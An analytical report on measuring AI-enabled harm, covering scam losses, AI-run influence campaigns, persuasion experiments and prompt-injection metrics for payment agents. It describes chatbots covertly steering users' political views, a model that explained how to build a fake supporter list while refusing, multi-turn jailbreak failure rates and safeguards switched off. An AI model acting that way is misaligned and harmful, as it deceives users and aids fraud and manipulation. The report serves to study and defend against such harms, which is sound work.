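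This total is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from $33 billion to $114 billion. Each respondent represents about 52,000 adults, so one person who lost $100,000 adds roughly $5 billion to the estimate. Large losses also raise the average substantially. The median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578, including scams against other members of respondents' households.

Gallup's total and the FTC's differ mainly because few victims report to federal agencies. In Gallup's survey, victims or their families reported 55% of the scams to a bank, but only 13% to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The figures also cover different things. Gallup left out identity theft, businesses' losses and scams against children, and asked each household only about its most costly scam.

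Even surveys are hard to compare because their definitions and methods differ. TechRadar reports an estimate by F-Secure, a security company, that 40 million Americans fell victim to scams within 12 months, well over twice Gallup's number. AARP found that 38% of adults had at some point lost money to fraud or had sensitive information misused, while Gallup found that scammers had tricked 24% into losing money.

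One way to correct for missing reports is to multiply the reported losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of America estimate that is about seven times the FBI's total. The estimate includes $6.3 billion for fraud that used AI, also about seven times the FBI's figure. Using the same multiple for AI fraud assumes that its victims are as likely as other victims to report it, and that they recognise and mention the AI.

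The multiplier must also reflect how reporting varies with the size of the loss. According to Gallup, federal agencies received reports of 3% of scams that cost less than $125, but 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Reported scams therefore account for a larger share of the money lost than of the victims. Dividing the FTC's $15.9 billion by Gallup's 13% reporting rate would give $122 billion, far above Gallup's estimate of $68 billion.

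### Victims' guesses about AI

Victims told Gallup that 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake, over five times the share of FBI complaints that mention AI. Part of the difference is probably because Gallup asked every victim directly about AI, while someone filing a complaint may not think to mention it. The survey included 472 affected households, so sampling error alone puts the share anywhere from about 7% to 17%. That range doesn't account for victims who were wrong about whether a scammer used AI, and Gallup acknowledges that AI use may be hard to detect.

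The 12% is a share of scams, not of losses. AI scams may have cost more or less than the average scam, so 12% of $68 billion, or about $8 billion, is not a sound estimate of what they cost Americans.

The 12% also doesn't show whether AI makes scams more successful, because the survey didn't measure how many attempts used AI. If AI was involved in 12% of successes and 5% of attempts, attempts with AI succeeded about 2.6 times as often as the others. If it was involved in 30% of attempts, those attempts succeeded about a third as often as the others.

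Gallup's data give a rough estimate of total attempts. About 41% of adults said they encountered a scam attempt at least once a day, which implies at least 40 billion attempts a year. With 15 million victims, at most about 1 attempt in 2,600 succeeded. But respondents may mistake honest marketing for a scam, and they can't count the attempts they failed to recognise. Some scams also begin without a message from the scammer. In the survey, 17% of scams started when the victim was buying something on a website.

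### What developers and security agencies report

AI developers can see how people use their models, so they don't have to rely on victims' guesses. Their threat reports describe operations they have detected and banned, such as a fake dating agency that OpenAI traced to Cambodia and a network of fake dating apps that Anthropic reported. These cases are good evidence that scammers use the models, but they can't show how common this is, because developers miss some scammers and publish only selected cases.

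The numbers in these reports also measure different things. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram chatbot that helped its users run romance scams and had more than 10,000 users a month. The same report described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The first number counts possible scammers and the second counts victims, and neither measures how much money anyone lost.

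Counts of banned accounts, such as Anthropic's 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, are an even weaker guide to harm. A rise could mean that misuse has grown, detection has improved or banned users are returning more often.

Developers can also count people who use a model to protect themselves. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. This is evidence that many people find it useful for checking suspicious messages, but not that it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose three people each check a message, and one of them would otherwise have paid. A scammer asks the model for one script and sends it to 50,000 people, and five of them pay. Although checks outnumber scam requests three to one, the model has saved one person and helped the scammer defraud five.

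The comparison could also understate the benefit of checking messages for scams. If a scammer needs hundreds of requests to keep up conversations with a single victim, three times as many requests to check messages could prevent far more losses than the scam requests cause. The comparison also depends on OpenAI recognising both kinds of use, and a scammer asking for an ordinary marketing email is harder to recognise than someone asking whether a message is a scam.

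The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Because this is a prediction, it provides no count of attempted or successful attacks, and it offers little evidence about consumer fraud because it concerns attacks on computer systems.

### How much of the harm AI added

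None of these records measures how much harm a model added, because none shows what the same criminals would have done without it. Suppose AI was involved in all $893 million of losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints. If the scammers would have taken 80% of that money anyway, AI added about $179 million. The added losses could also exceed $893 million, because AI may have made other scams possible whose victims didn't realize it was used.

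The growth in reported losses also leaves AI's effect on fraud unclear. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of 57% a year. After ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, they rose to $20.9 billion in 2025, an average of 27% a year. Losses therefore grew faster before chatbots became widely available. AI may still have increased them, since the earlier growth may have come from the pandemic or the spread of cryptocurrency, and losses might have levelled off without AI.

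A random sample of fraud cases could provide better evidence on AI use. Banks could identify the cases, and investigators could work with platforms and developers to find out whether the scammers had used a model and for what. This would replace victims' guesses and reveal uses they can't see, such as translation. Platforms could also publish how many scam messages they block and estimate how many get through, which would supply the missing count of attempts.

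To estimate marginal harm, researchers would also need to compare what happens with and without access to a model, and bans offer one way to do this. Suppose a scam operation sends 100,000 messages a day on a messaging platform. After the model's developer bans the operation's accounts, it sends only 40,000 a day for ten days, then switches to another model and returns to its old level. If similar operations that kept their access showed no such drop, the ban probably prevented about 600,000 messages. If 1 message in 20,000 leads to a loss of $2,000, those messages would have cost 30 victims a total of $60,000.

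If the number of messages didn't fall after the ban, the model might have added very little harm, even if it had written every earlier message. The researchers would still need to track payments, because the later messages might deceive fewer people.

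## Influence operations and harms that do not add up person by person

Influence operations are partly or wholly covert efforts to sway public debate or political decisions. Researchers can add up fraud losses in dollars, but they have no comparable unit for the harm these operations cause. The effect on each person is usually small and fades, a few posts may get most of the audience, and the outcome may depend on whether the total effect passes a threshold.

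### When 2,000 votes decide an election

Suppose 2 million people vote in an election between two candidates. An operation reaches 100,000 of them and persuades 2% to switch sides, which is 2,000 votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 4,000.

If the operation's candidate would otherwise have lost by 3,000 votes, the candidate now wins by 1,000. If the candidate would have lost by 5,000, or would have won anyway, the result stays the same. The operation can decide only a very close race, because it changes the margin by 4,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. If it persuaded the same 2,000 people to stay home instead of switching, the margin would change by only 2,000.

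A developer has to choose its safeguards before anyone knows the margin. Suppose that without the operation, the candidate it supports is equally likely to finish anywhere from 100,000 votes behind to 100,000 ahead. The operation then has a 2% chance of deciding the election, and halving the number of people it persuades would cut this to 1%. The expected harm is therefore roughly proportional to the number of votes moved, as in fraud, even though the harm in a single election is all or nothing. Across 50 such elections, operators could expect to decide one. If the elections were independent, the chance of deciding at least one would be 64%.

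Successes can also cancel out. If a rival operation persuades another 2,000 people to switch the other way, the two operations have 4,000 successes in total but no net effect on the margin.

When a few posts reach most of an influence operation's audience, a small sample of posts is a poor guide to the whole operation. Suppose an operation publishes 1,000 posts, of which 999 reach 50 people each and one reaches a million. That one post accounts for 95% of the audience, but a tester who examines 100 random posts has a 90% chance of missing it.

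### Paid conversations and ordinary use

The 2% in the example is an assumption. Researchers who had AI models argue with people about politics have often measured larger effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports large UK experiments in which a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. These differences were 2.9 and 3.6 percentage points, so the conversations must have moved people by roughly 10 points on a scale of agreement. Someone can move 10 points and still disagree, so this doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

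The participants were crowd-workers, who received a fixed fee and could stop after two turns. On average they continued for seven turns and nine minutes.

Changing opinions is also different from changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people who had discussed a neutral topic with an AI. But the effect on support for a petition was uncorrelated with the effect on signing it. According to the paper, such conversations may also be difficult to scale outside a paid survey.

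Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with features like ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks.

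The first group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Effect in the intended direction | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
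|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

If both methods worked as well on candidates as on UBI, open conversations with 100,000 voters would move 21,000 votes, while hidden persuasion would move about 1,000, or possibly none. Both numbers would probably be lower in a real election, since Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because few people have firm views on it.

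The researchers attribute the gap to how rarely UBI came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Even if the entire effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, it was only about 0.057 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it had time to fade.

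In a separate test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, they instructed the chatbot to present social media favourably. This shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. At that rate, the effect would halve about every four weeks, so an operation that persuaded 2,000 voters eight weeks before an election would have about 500 still persuaded on election day. Both measurements are imprecise, and the effect may fade more slowly after the first few weeks.

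These experiments are most relevant to a company that steers its own chatbot, because it already has an audience. A single change to the chatbot's instructions can affect every conversation at once. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. If half of the 2 million voters used a steered chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point among them would move 10,000 votes.

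An outside operator with fake accounts first has to get people to stop and talk. If its conversations were as persuasive as the open ones about UBI, an operation that reached 100,000 people would have to draw almost 10% of them into a full conversation to move 2,000 votes. If only 1 in 1,000 stopped to talk, it would move about 21 votes.

### Models that run simulated campaigns

*An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes the company's first test of whether a model could plan and carry out a whole influence campaign without human help. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

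Anthropic made the test more demanding during the summer. The model now receives tools for creating or buying accounts, posting messages and tracking results on several simulated social media platforms, and has to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The simulation bans some accounts and limits how often others can post, to test whether the model can adapt. In one scenario, the model poses as ordinary citizens to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it looks for divisions between demographic groups and inflames them with emotional messages.

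Fully trained models refuse both tasks, so Anthropic measures how well a model could perform them by testing a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training. The results also suggest what attackers could do with an equally capable open model after removing its safeguards.

Each model attempts each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty, which differ in the number of personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. These are the median scores at the hardest level, out of a maximum of 32.

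| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Later in September, Anthropic found the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the higher of its two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model passes this threshold if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships with its targets, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

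Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate models near the threshold. The targets were also simulations by Claude rather than people. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the same chatbot technology had ten times the effect when people sat down to discuss the subject, so a simulated user that reads every post may be a poor stand-in for someone who scrolls past most of them.

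*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Mythos 5.1's successor. The card again covers influence campaigns. On the September test, a newer model could beat Mythos 5.1 by at most 2.5 points in one scenario and 3.5 in the other, so a higher score would be weak evidence that the newer model is much more capable.

An attacker who uses Claude also has to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's April tests included 600 single requests about elections, half harmful and half legitimate. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that followed an influence operation's tactics step by step, the rates dropped to 94% and 90%. Mythos 5.1 scored 90% on a newer multi-turn election test in September. That month, Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 had become worse at handling conversations about influence operations.

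If each conversation independently has a 6% chance of failing, an operator who starts ten has a 46% chance of at least one failure. At 10% per conversation, the chance is 65%. But a failure may give the operator very little. In one test, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 refused each time, but while refusing, it described how to put such a list together.

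An operator could reuse that description indefinitely. But if a campaign needs 1,000 fresh replies and each conversation has a 10% chance of producing one, the operator has to start about 10,000 conversations, which gives the developer many chances to close the accounts.

### Measuring how far a campaign spreads

In 2025, Anthropic banned an operator who sold influence to political clients and used Claude to direct more than 100 social media personas. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Nobody knows how many people they persuaded, and it may have been none. If they reached 50,000 people and persuaded 2%, they changed 1,000 minds, divided among clients with different aims.

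Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, which Ben Nimmo wrote in 2020, avoids this problem by ranking operations by how far their messages spread. Investigators can observe the criteria for every category without knowing what anyone believes. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation reaches either one community on several platforms or several communities on one platform. Category Three operations spread through many communities on many platforms, Category Four operations reach mainstream media, and Category Five operations are spread by celebrities and other prominent people. Category Six operations lead to a policy response or a call for violence.

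In October 2026, OpenAI used the scale to rate two operations it had banned from ChatGPT. It rated one Category Five and the other Category Four, the first time it had reported campaigns it considered high-impact, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

The Category Five operation originated in Russia and targeted Latin America. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a fake persona the operators apparently used to control a self-styled research centre. The centre's local employees did not know they were working for a Russian group. The Category Four operation originated in Iran and placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines.

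A success rate per voter would not reflect how these operations worked, because one editor who accepts an article can bring it thousands of readers and the outlet's credibility. Having ChatGPT refuse to write propaganda would also have done little to stop the Russian operators. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. Those reports described the operation's successes, which the operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

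The Breakout Scale ranks operations, so its categories cannot be added to give a total. Two Category Two operations don't amount to one Category Four operation. A message can also be widely shared without persuading anyone. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale works poorly for operations that do not depend on wide exposure. If AI agents spent months befriending 500 election officials in one online community, the operation would be in Category One, however much damage it did.

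### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Early cost models focused on writing. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser compared paying people to write posts with paying them to check a model's drafts. If checking a draft takes a quarter as long as writing a post, the model saves money when more than a quarter of its drafts are usable. Musser also estimated the break-even point at about 25%, and calculated that a highly reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70%. Monitoring by developers would add little to the costs of propagandists who could switch to an open model.

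Those estimates were made when a person was expected to check each post, and they cover only the cost of content. Suppose an operation spends $20,000 on content and $80,000 on getting people to see it, through fake accounts, advertisements and paid promoters. If AI makes the content free, the same $100,000 reaches only 25% more people. If AI also makes distribution ten times cheaper, it reaches 12.5 times as many people as before.

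So far, there is more evidence that AI reduces the cost of content. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova who used Claude to mass-produce articles. DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but it remains uncertain whether they influence public opinion. The personas that never went viral support the view that distribution is the bottleneck. So does the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers controlled the whole platform.

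The opposing view is that coordinated AI agents could handle distribution too. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes "AI swarms", groups of agents that persist over time, adapt to platform feedback and make a campaign look like ordinary social interaction. Moderators can't identify such a campaign from isolated messages. Schroeder built a simulated platform and ran campaigns on it in configurations of up to 100,000 agents, and the campaigns changed the simulated population's beliefs. But the experimenter chooses the settings that determine how those beliefs change, so the result shows that software can coordinate a very large campaign, not that people would believe it.

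The disagreement is about whether agents can build an audience. Fake accounts are cheap, but they start with no followers. Agents would make distribution cheaper if they could gain real followers over several months before the platform noticed that the accounts were connected. Researchers could check for this by tracking how many real people follow or reply to each fake account and how long each account lasts.

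Known campaigns may also make the bottleneck look tighter than it is, because an operation that blends in well is less likely to appear in a developer's report. Operators don't always have to build an audience, either. The Iranian operators reached the existing audiences of the outlets that published their articles.

### Damage to trust

An influence operation can do harm even if it persuades no one. Suppose an editor learns that 1 in 100 pitches from unknown freelancers comes from a foreign government, and stops accepting them. Ninety-nine honest writers lose work for every fake one, even though no propaganda reached a reader. Similarly, if voters hear that 5% of the accounts praising a candidate are fake and can't tell which, they may discount the real ones too.

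A persuasion trial measures whether people move towards the attacker's position, so it would not detect a general loss of trust. Someone who stops believing anything about an election would count as a failed attempt. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, noted that knowledge of influence operations came largely from social media data. Such data can show who shared a post, but not who stopped trusting genuine news because of it.

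Surveys could follow the same people's trust in elections and the press over several years, but it would be hard to separate an operation's effect from the effects of ordinary politics and of news coverage about the operation. A developer's public report on an operation helps people recognise similar fakes, but it may also lead them to doubt more of what is real.

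## Choosing harm measures for deployment decisions

The way a developer measures harm can change which of two releases looks safer. Suppose a developer has two versions of an AI agent that can make payments. Attackers make a million prompt injection attempts a day against either one, and each success costs a user $200. Release A fails on 0.2% of attempts every day, so attackers succeed 2,000 times and users lose $400,000. Release B has a common-mode failure. It resists every attempt on 99% of days, but on the other 1% it fails on 10% of attempts, and users lose $20 million in a day. Release B looks safer by average daily loss, which is $200,000, but Release A looks safer by the loss on the worst day.

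The table below also assumes that each attempt costs the attacker 5 cents, that users give the agent a billion tasks a day, and that a tenth of the attempts target people over 75. Release A fails equally often for everyone, but 60% of Release B's victims are over 75. Without Release A, its users would have chosen similar agents, and 90% of its losses would have happened anyway. Release B's weakness is in a feature no other agent has, so none of its losses would have happened without it.

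| Measure | Release A | Release B | Better release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, averaged over all days | 0.2% | 0.1% | B |
| Success within 1,000 attempts on a random day | 86% | 1% | B |
| Expected total harm per day | $400,000 | $200,000 | B |
| Tail loss (average of the worst 1% of days) | $424,000 | $20 million | A |
| Attacker's cost per success, attacking every day | $25 | $50 | B |
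| Attacker's cost per success, attacking only on days when it works | $25 | about 50 cents | A |
| Marginal harm per day | $40,000 | $200,000 | A |
| Prevalence (share of tasks that end in a hijacking) | 2 per million | 1 per million | B |
| Losses per day among people over 75 | $40,000 | $120,000 | A |

Different assumptions about competing agents or the victims' ages could reverse the results for marginal harm and for people over 75, but Release A's advantage in tail loss follows from the failure rates alone.

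### What each measure needs and leaves out

Attack success rate is the easiest measure to obtain, because a tester needs only a set of attacks and a way to judge the results. But it leaves out how often attackers try and how much victims lose. A test on a single day can also mislead, because there is a 99% chance that 1,000 attempts against Release B on a random day would all fail. A developer can also lower the rate without making anyone safer by adding to the test old attacks that no longer work.

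When measuring success within k attempts, the tester also has to choose the period over which the attacker can spread those attempts. An attacker who makes 50 attempts against Release B every day for a year has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 1% for an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts on one day. The measure suits cases where the attacker needs only one success. But it counts one hijacked agent the same as 100,000, and a developer can make the result look better by choosing a small k.

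Expected total harm comes closest to what victims experience, but it depends on the number of attempts and the loss per success, which developers often know least about. The estimate multiplies its inputs, so lowering each of four factors by 30% lowers the result by 76%. Because it is an average, it also doesn't show whether the losses are concentrated on a few people or a few days.

Tail loss measures the bad days, but a developer may not have seen one yet. To rule out bad days as frequent as Release B's at 95% confidence, the developer would need 299 days without one. Tail loss also depends on whether losses are totaled by day or by year. In about 97% of years, Release B would cost users less than Release A. In the worst 1% of years, it would cost an average of about $192 million, compared with $146 million for Release A. Release B's tail loss is 47 times as high as Release A's when measured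 by day, but only 1.3 times as high when measured by year. The daily measure is more suitable for a company that has to refund victims the same week.

Measuring the attacker's effort per success can distinguish between models that have the same attack success rate within k attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare a model that complies with a harmful request at once with one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Attacks on both have a 100% success rate within ten attempts, but the second model takes ten times the effort. The measure requires knowing which attack takes the least effort, so a developer that tests only laborious attacks will report a figure that is too high. Attackers can also do the laborious part on a different model. An attack that the researchers developed on one open model worked on 15% of requests when they reused it on another.

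For Release B, the attacker's cost per success depends on whether they run tests before attacking. An attacker who spends $2.50 on 50 test attempts each morning pays about $250 to find each bad day, which adds almost nothing to the cost of 100,000 successes. Even an accurate cost per success doesn't include the victim's losses.

Nobody can observe marginal harm directly, so a developer has to estimate it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests three stages for judging whether people will misuse a system: whether it can do the harmful task, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way in practice. At the second stage, researchers compare the system's cost and quality with those of other methods, including human work.

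Developers can use marginal harm to excuse their own weak agents by pointing to one another's. If five companies each deploy an agent as weak as Release A, and each agent causes $400,000 in losses a day, users lose $2 million a day in total. Yet each company can truthfully report almost no marginal harm if its users would otherwise have switched to the other four agents.

Social media platforms often report prevalence, usually the share of views that go to harmful content. For an AI agent, it could be the share of tasks that end in a hijacking. Estimating it requires a random sample and accurate labels. A sample of a million tasks would include only about two hijackings for Release A. A quarterly report on Release B has a 40% chance of showing none, because 90 days can pass without a bad day. If harmless use doubles, prevalence halves, even if the number of victims stays the same. A developer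 that fails to recognise harmful uses will also report a lower figure.

To measure harm to the worst-affected group, the developer must know who the victims are, which may mean collecting data it would otherwise not hold. It must also choose the groups. Release B fails on an average of 0.6% of attempts against people over 75. If the developer instead counts everyone over 50 as one group, and that group receives 40% of the attempts, the measured rate could fall to about 0.18% even though the same people would lose money.

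### Counting the people a safeguard blocks

None of these measures includes the cost to honest users when a safeguard wrongly blocks their tasks. Suppose Release A wrongly blocks 50,000 tasks a day and Release B wrongly blocks 200,000. If each block costs the user $2 in lost time, blocks add $100,000 a day to Release A's cost and $400,000 to Release B's. The totals are $500,000 and $600,000, so Release A becomes cheaper.

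Each day, Release B saves users $200,000 in fraud losses but blocks 150,000 more tasks, so it is cheaper only if a block costs less than about $1.33. An average cost of $2 per block could combine a traveller who loses a minute rebooking a hotel with a small business that misses a payroll deadline. If most blocks affect speakers of one language because the safeguard misreads it, the developer should report the cost to those speakers separately, as it would fraud losses for people over 75.

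The same calculation can show when a stricter setting isn't worth it. If tightening Release A's safeguard prevented another 500 hijackings a day, users would save $100,000, but if it also blocked another 80,000 honest tasks, they would lose $160,000.

### Should every release meet a fixed failure rate?

A per-interaction floor is a minimum level of robustness that a release must meet no matter how small its total harm is. If the floor allows at most 0.1% of attempts to succeed, Release A is not robust enough. Release B barely passes if the developer averages over all days, but fails if the floor applies to each day separately.

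One argument for a floor is that attackers will find and reuse any known failure, so a developer shouldn't count on that failure staying rare. This has happened with jailbreaks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic noted that many effective universal jailbreaks that get past most models' refusals were widely known.

But attackers ignore some known weaknesses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a decade of research on images altered to fool AI classifiers. The paper that started it has over 18,000 citations, more than 7,700 of them in work on such attacks. Yet as of early 2025, they had seen no documented case of a criminal using the field's main technique to cause harm in a real system. People who wanted to fool a vision system did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

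Supporters of a floor can reply that altering an image in this way takes skill, while anyone can copy a text that hijacks an agent. This reply is convincing for jailbreaks and prompt injections that spread as text, but weaker for attacks that need an expert each time or that earn the attacker less than a simpler method would.

The other argument for a floor is that each person is owed protection, whatever the total. Suppose that each day an agent saves a million users 50 cents each, while 2,000 others lose $200 each. The net benefit is $100,000 a day, but it doesn't compensate the 2,000 who lost money.

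A limit on the failure rate per attempt is a poor way to protect people equally, because some face many more attempts than others. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone whose agent encounters one injection a year has a 0.1% chance of a loss, while someone whose agent encounters 1,000 has a 63% chance. Anyone who supports a minimum level of protection for reasons of fairness should therefore want a limit on each person's yearly risk. A developer might meet that limit by giving heavily targeted users stronger safeguards.

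Opponents of near-perfect robustness targets argue that the money spent reaching them would prevent more harm elsewhere. Release A costs users $146 million a year. If its developer cuts the failure rate tenfold, to 0.02%, it prevents about $131 million of that loss. Another tenfold cut prevents $13 million, and a third prevents only $1.3 million. If each cut costs $20 million a year, only the first saves more than it costs. If a bank instead spent $20 million on payment checks that stopped 5% of $1 billion in yearly fraud from all sources, it would save customers $50 million.

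Ehghaghi and colleagues make the related argument that defenders should try to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness. Herley's work on fraud supports this for attackers who want money, since such attackers stop when the average attempt no longer pays.

Supporters of a floor can also reasonably reply that the developer can't make a bank check payments, so its users may get neither a floor nor payment checks. Nobody can recover leaked medical records the way banks can sometimes recover money. And a cost that deters attackers this year may not deter them next year, when computing is cheaper.

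The developer can, however, limit losses in its own product without lowering the failure rate. If Release A required users to confirm any payment over $50, and a hijacked agent could make only one payment before the user noticed, daily losses would fall from $400,000 to at most $100,000. A rule based only on the failure rate would not take this reduction into account.

A floor makes most sense when one successful attack could be a disaster, because nobody can make up for it afterwards. For losses of $200 that a bank or the developer can limit, a ceiling on total harm and a limit on each person's risk would protect people better for the same money.

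### What developers' frameworks measure

The largest developers publish frameworks for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. These frameworks focus on disasters and mostly leave high-volume fraud to other policies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy sets no maximum attack success rate. Anthropic explained when it updated the scaling policy in 2024 that fraud comes under its Usage Policy.

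Anthropic's February risk report gives an example of such an argument. The company expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it is most concerned about universal jailbreaks that keep working. It had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. It had found none since introducing stronger classifiers in May 2025, although it took longer than it had hoped to fix some jailbreaks that testers reported privately.

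That standard would be far too weak for fraud, because a fraudster can profit from a jailbreak that lasts only a day. If 10% to 20% of Release B's days were bad instead of 1%, users would lose an average of $2 million to $4 million a day.

In August, Anthropic estimated the risk from new kinds of biological weapons by multiplying three probabilities, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). They are a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group would try, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group, and between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 for ten groups. The range for ten groups matches the range of estimates Mowshowitz reports.

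The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, although none of the three inputs varies by more than a factor of ten. Mowshowitz objects that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and asks how many attempts each group can make. The models by Murray and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues include the number of attempts as a separate factor.

The calculation also helps explain why developers put disasters first. According to Anthropic, a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. At 0.2% a year, the top of its range, the expected damage would still be tens of billions. But Gallup's estimate of yearly US scam losses is similar, at $68 billion. Nobody knows how much of that loss AI adds, so expected harm alone doesn't justify leaving fraud out.

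A safeguard's success rate also excludes traffic that doesn't pass through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in coverage lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000. If a classifier stops 99% of the harmful requests it checks but checks only 95% of them, nearly 6% get through, and most of those never reached the classifier.

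OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Even Gallup's estimate for all US scams is below that economic threshold. To qualify for close tracking, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and "net new", and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass fraud could count as net new, because OpenAI includes outcomes that were previously impossible at the same scale or cost. It would still have to meet the other criteria, and many banks can stop or reverse some fraudulent payments.

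OpenAI considers attack volume in cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Before release, an internal advisory group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

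OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has a lower threshold. Its definition of systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Release A would take nearly seven years to cause $1 billion in losses, through millions of separate thefts. Losses on Release B's worst day would be only 2% of that amount. The definition doesn't specify whether five million thefts of $200 using the same prompt injection would count as one incident.

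On OpenAI's reading, then, these laws require it to assess catastrophic and systemic risks, but they don't clearly require it to add up small losses across many victims. OpenAI considers monitoring for influence operations after release more useful than testing beforehand, and describes its approach to measuring manipulation as exploratory. When it published the governance framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

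Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a measure of total harm. When a model reaches a dangerous capability level, Google may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often people have tried similar misuse, and what other public models can do. At the highest levels, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't give a number for acceptable risk. Its misuse categories are biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, each at "severe scale".

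Google reasons that releasing its model probably adds little risk if other models are as capable and have few safeguards. The five equally weak agents show why this reasoning is dangerous. Google also acknowledges that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for separating what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

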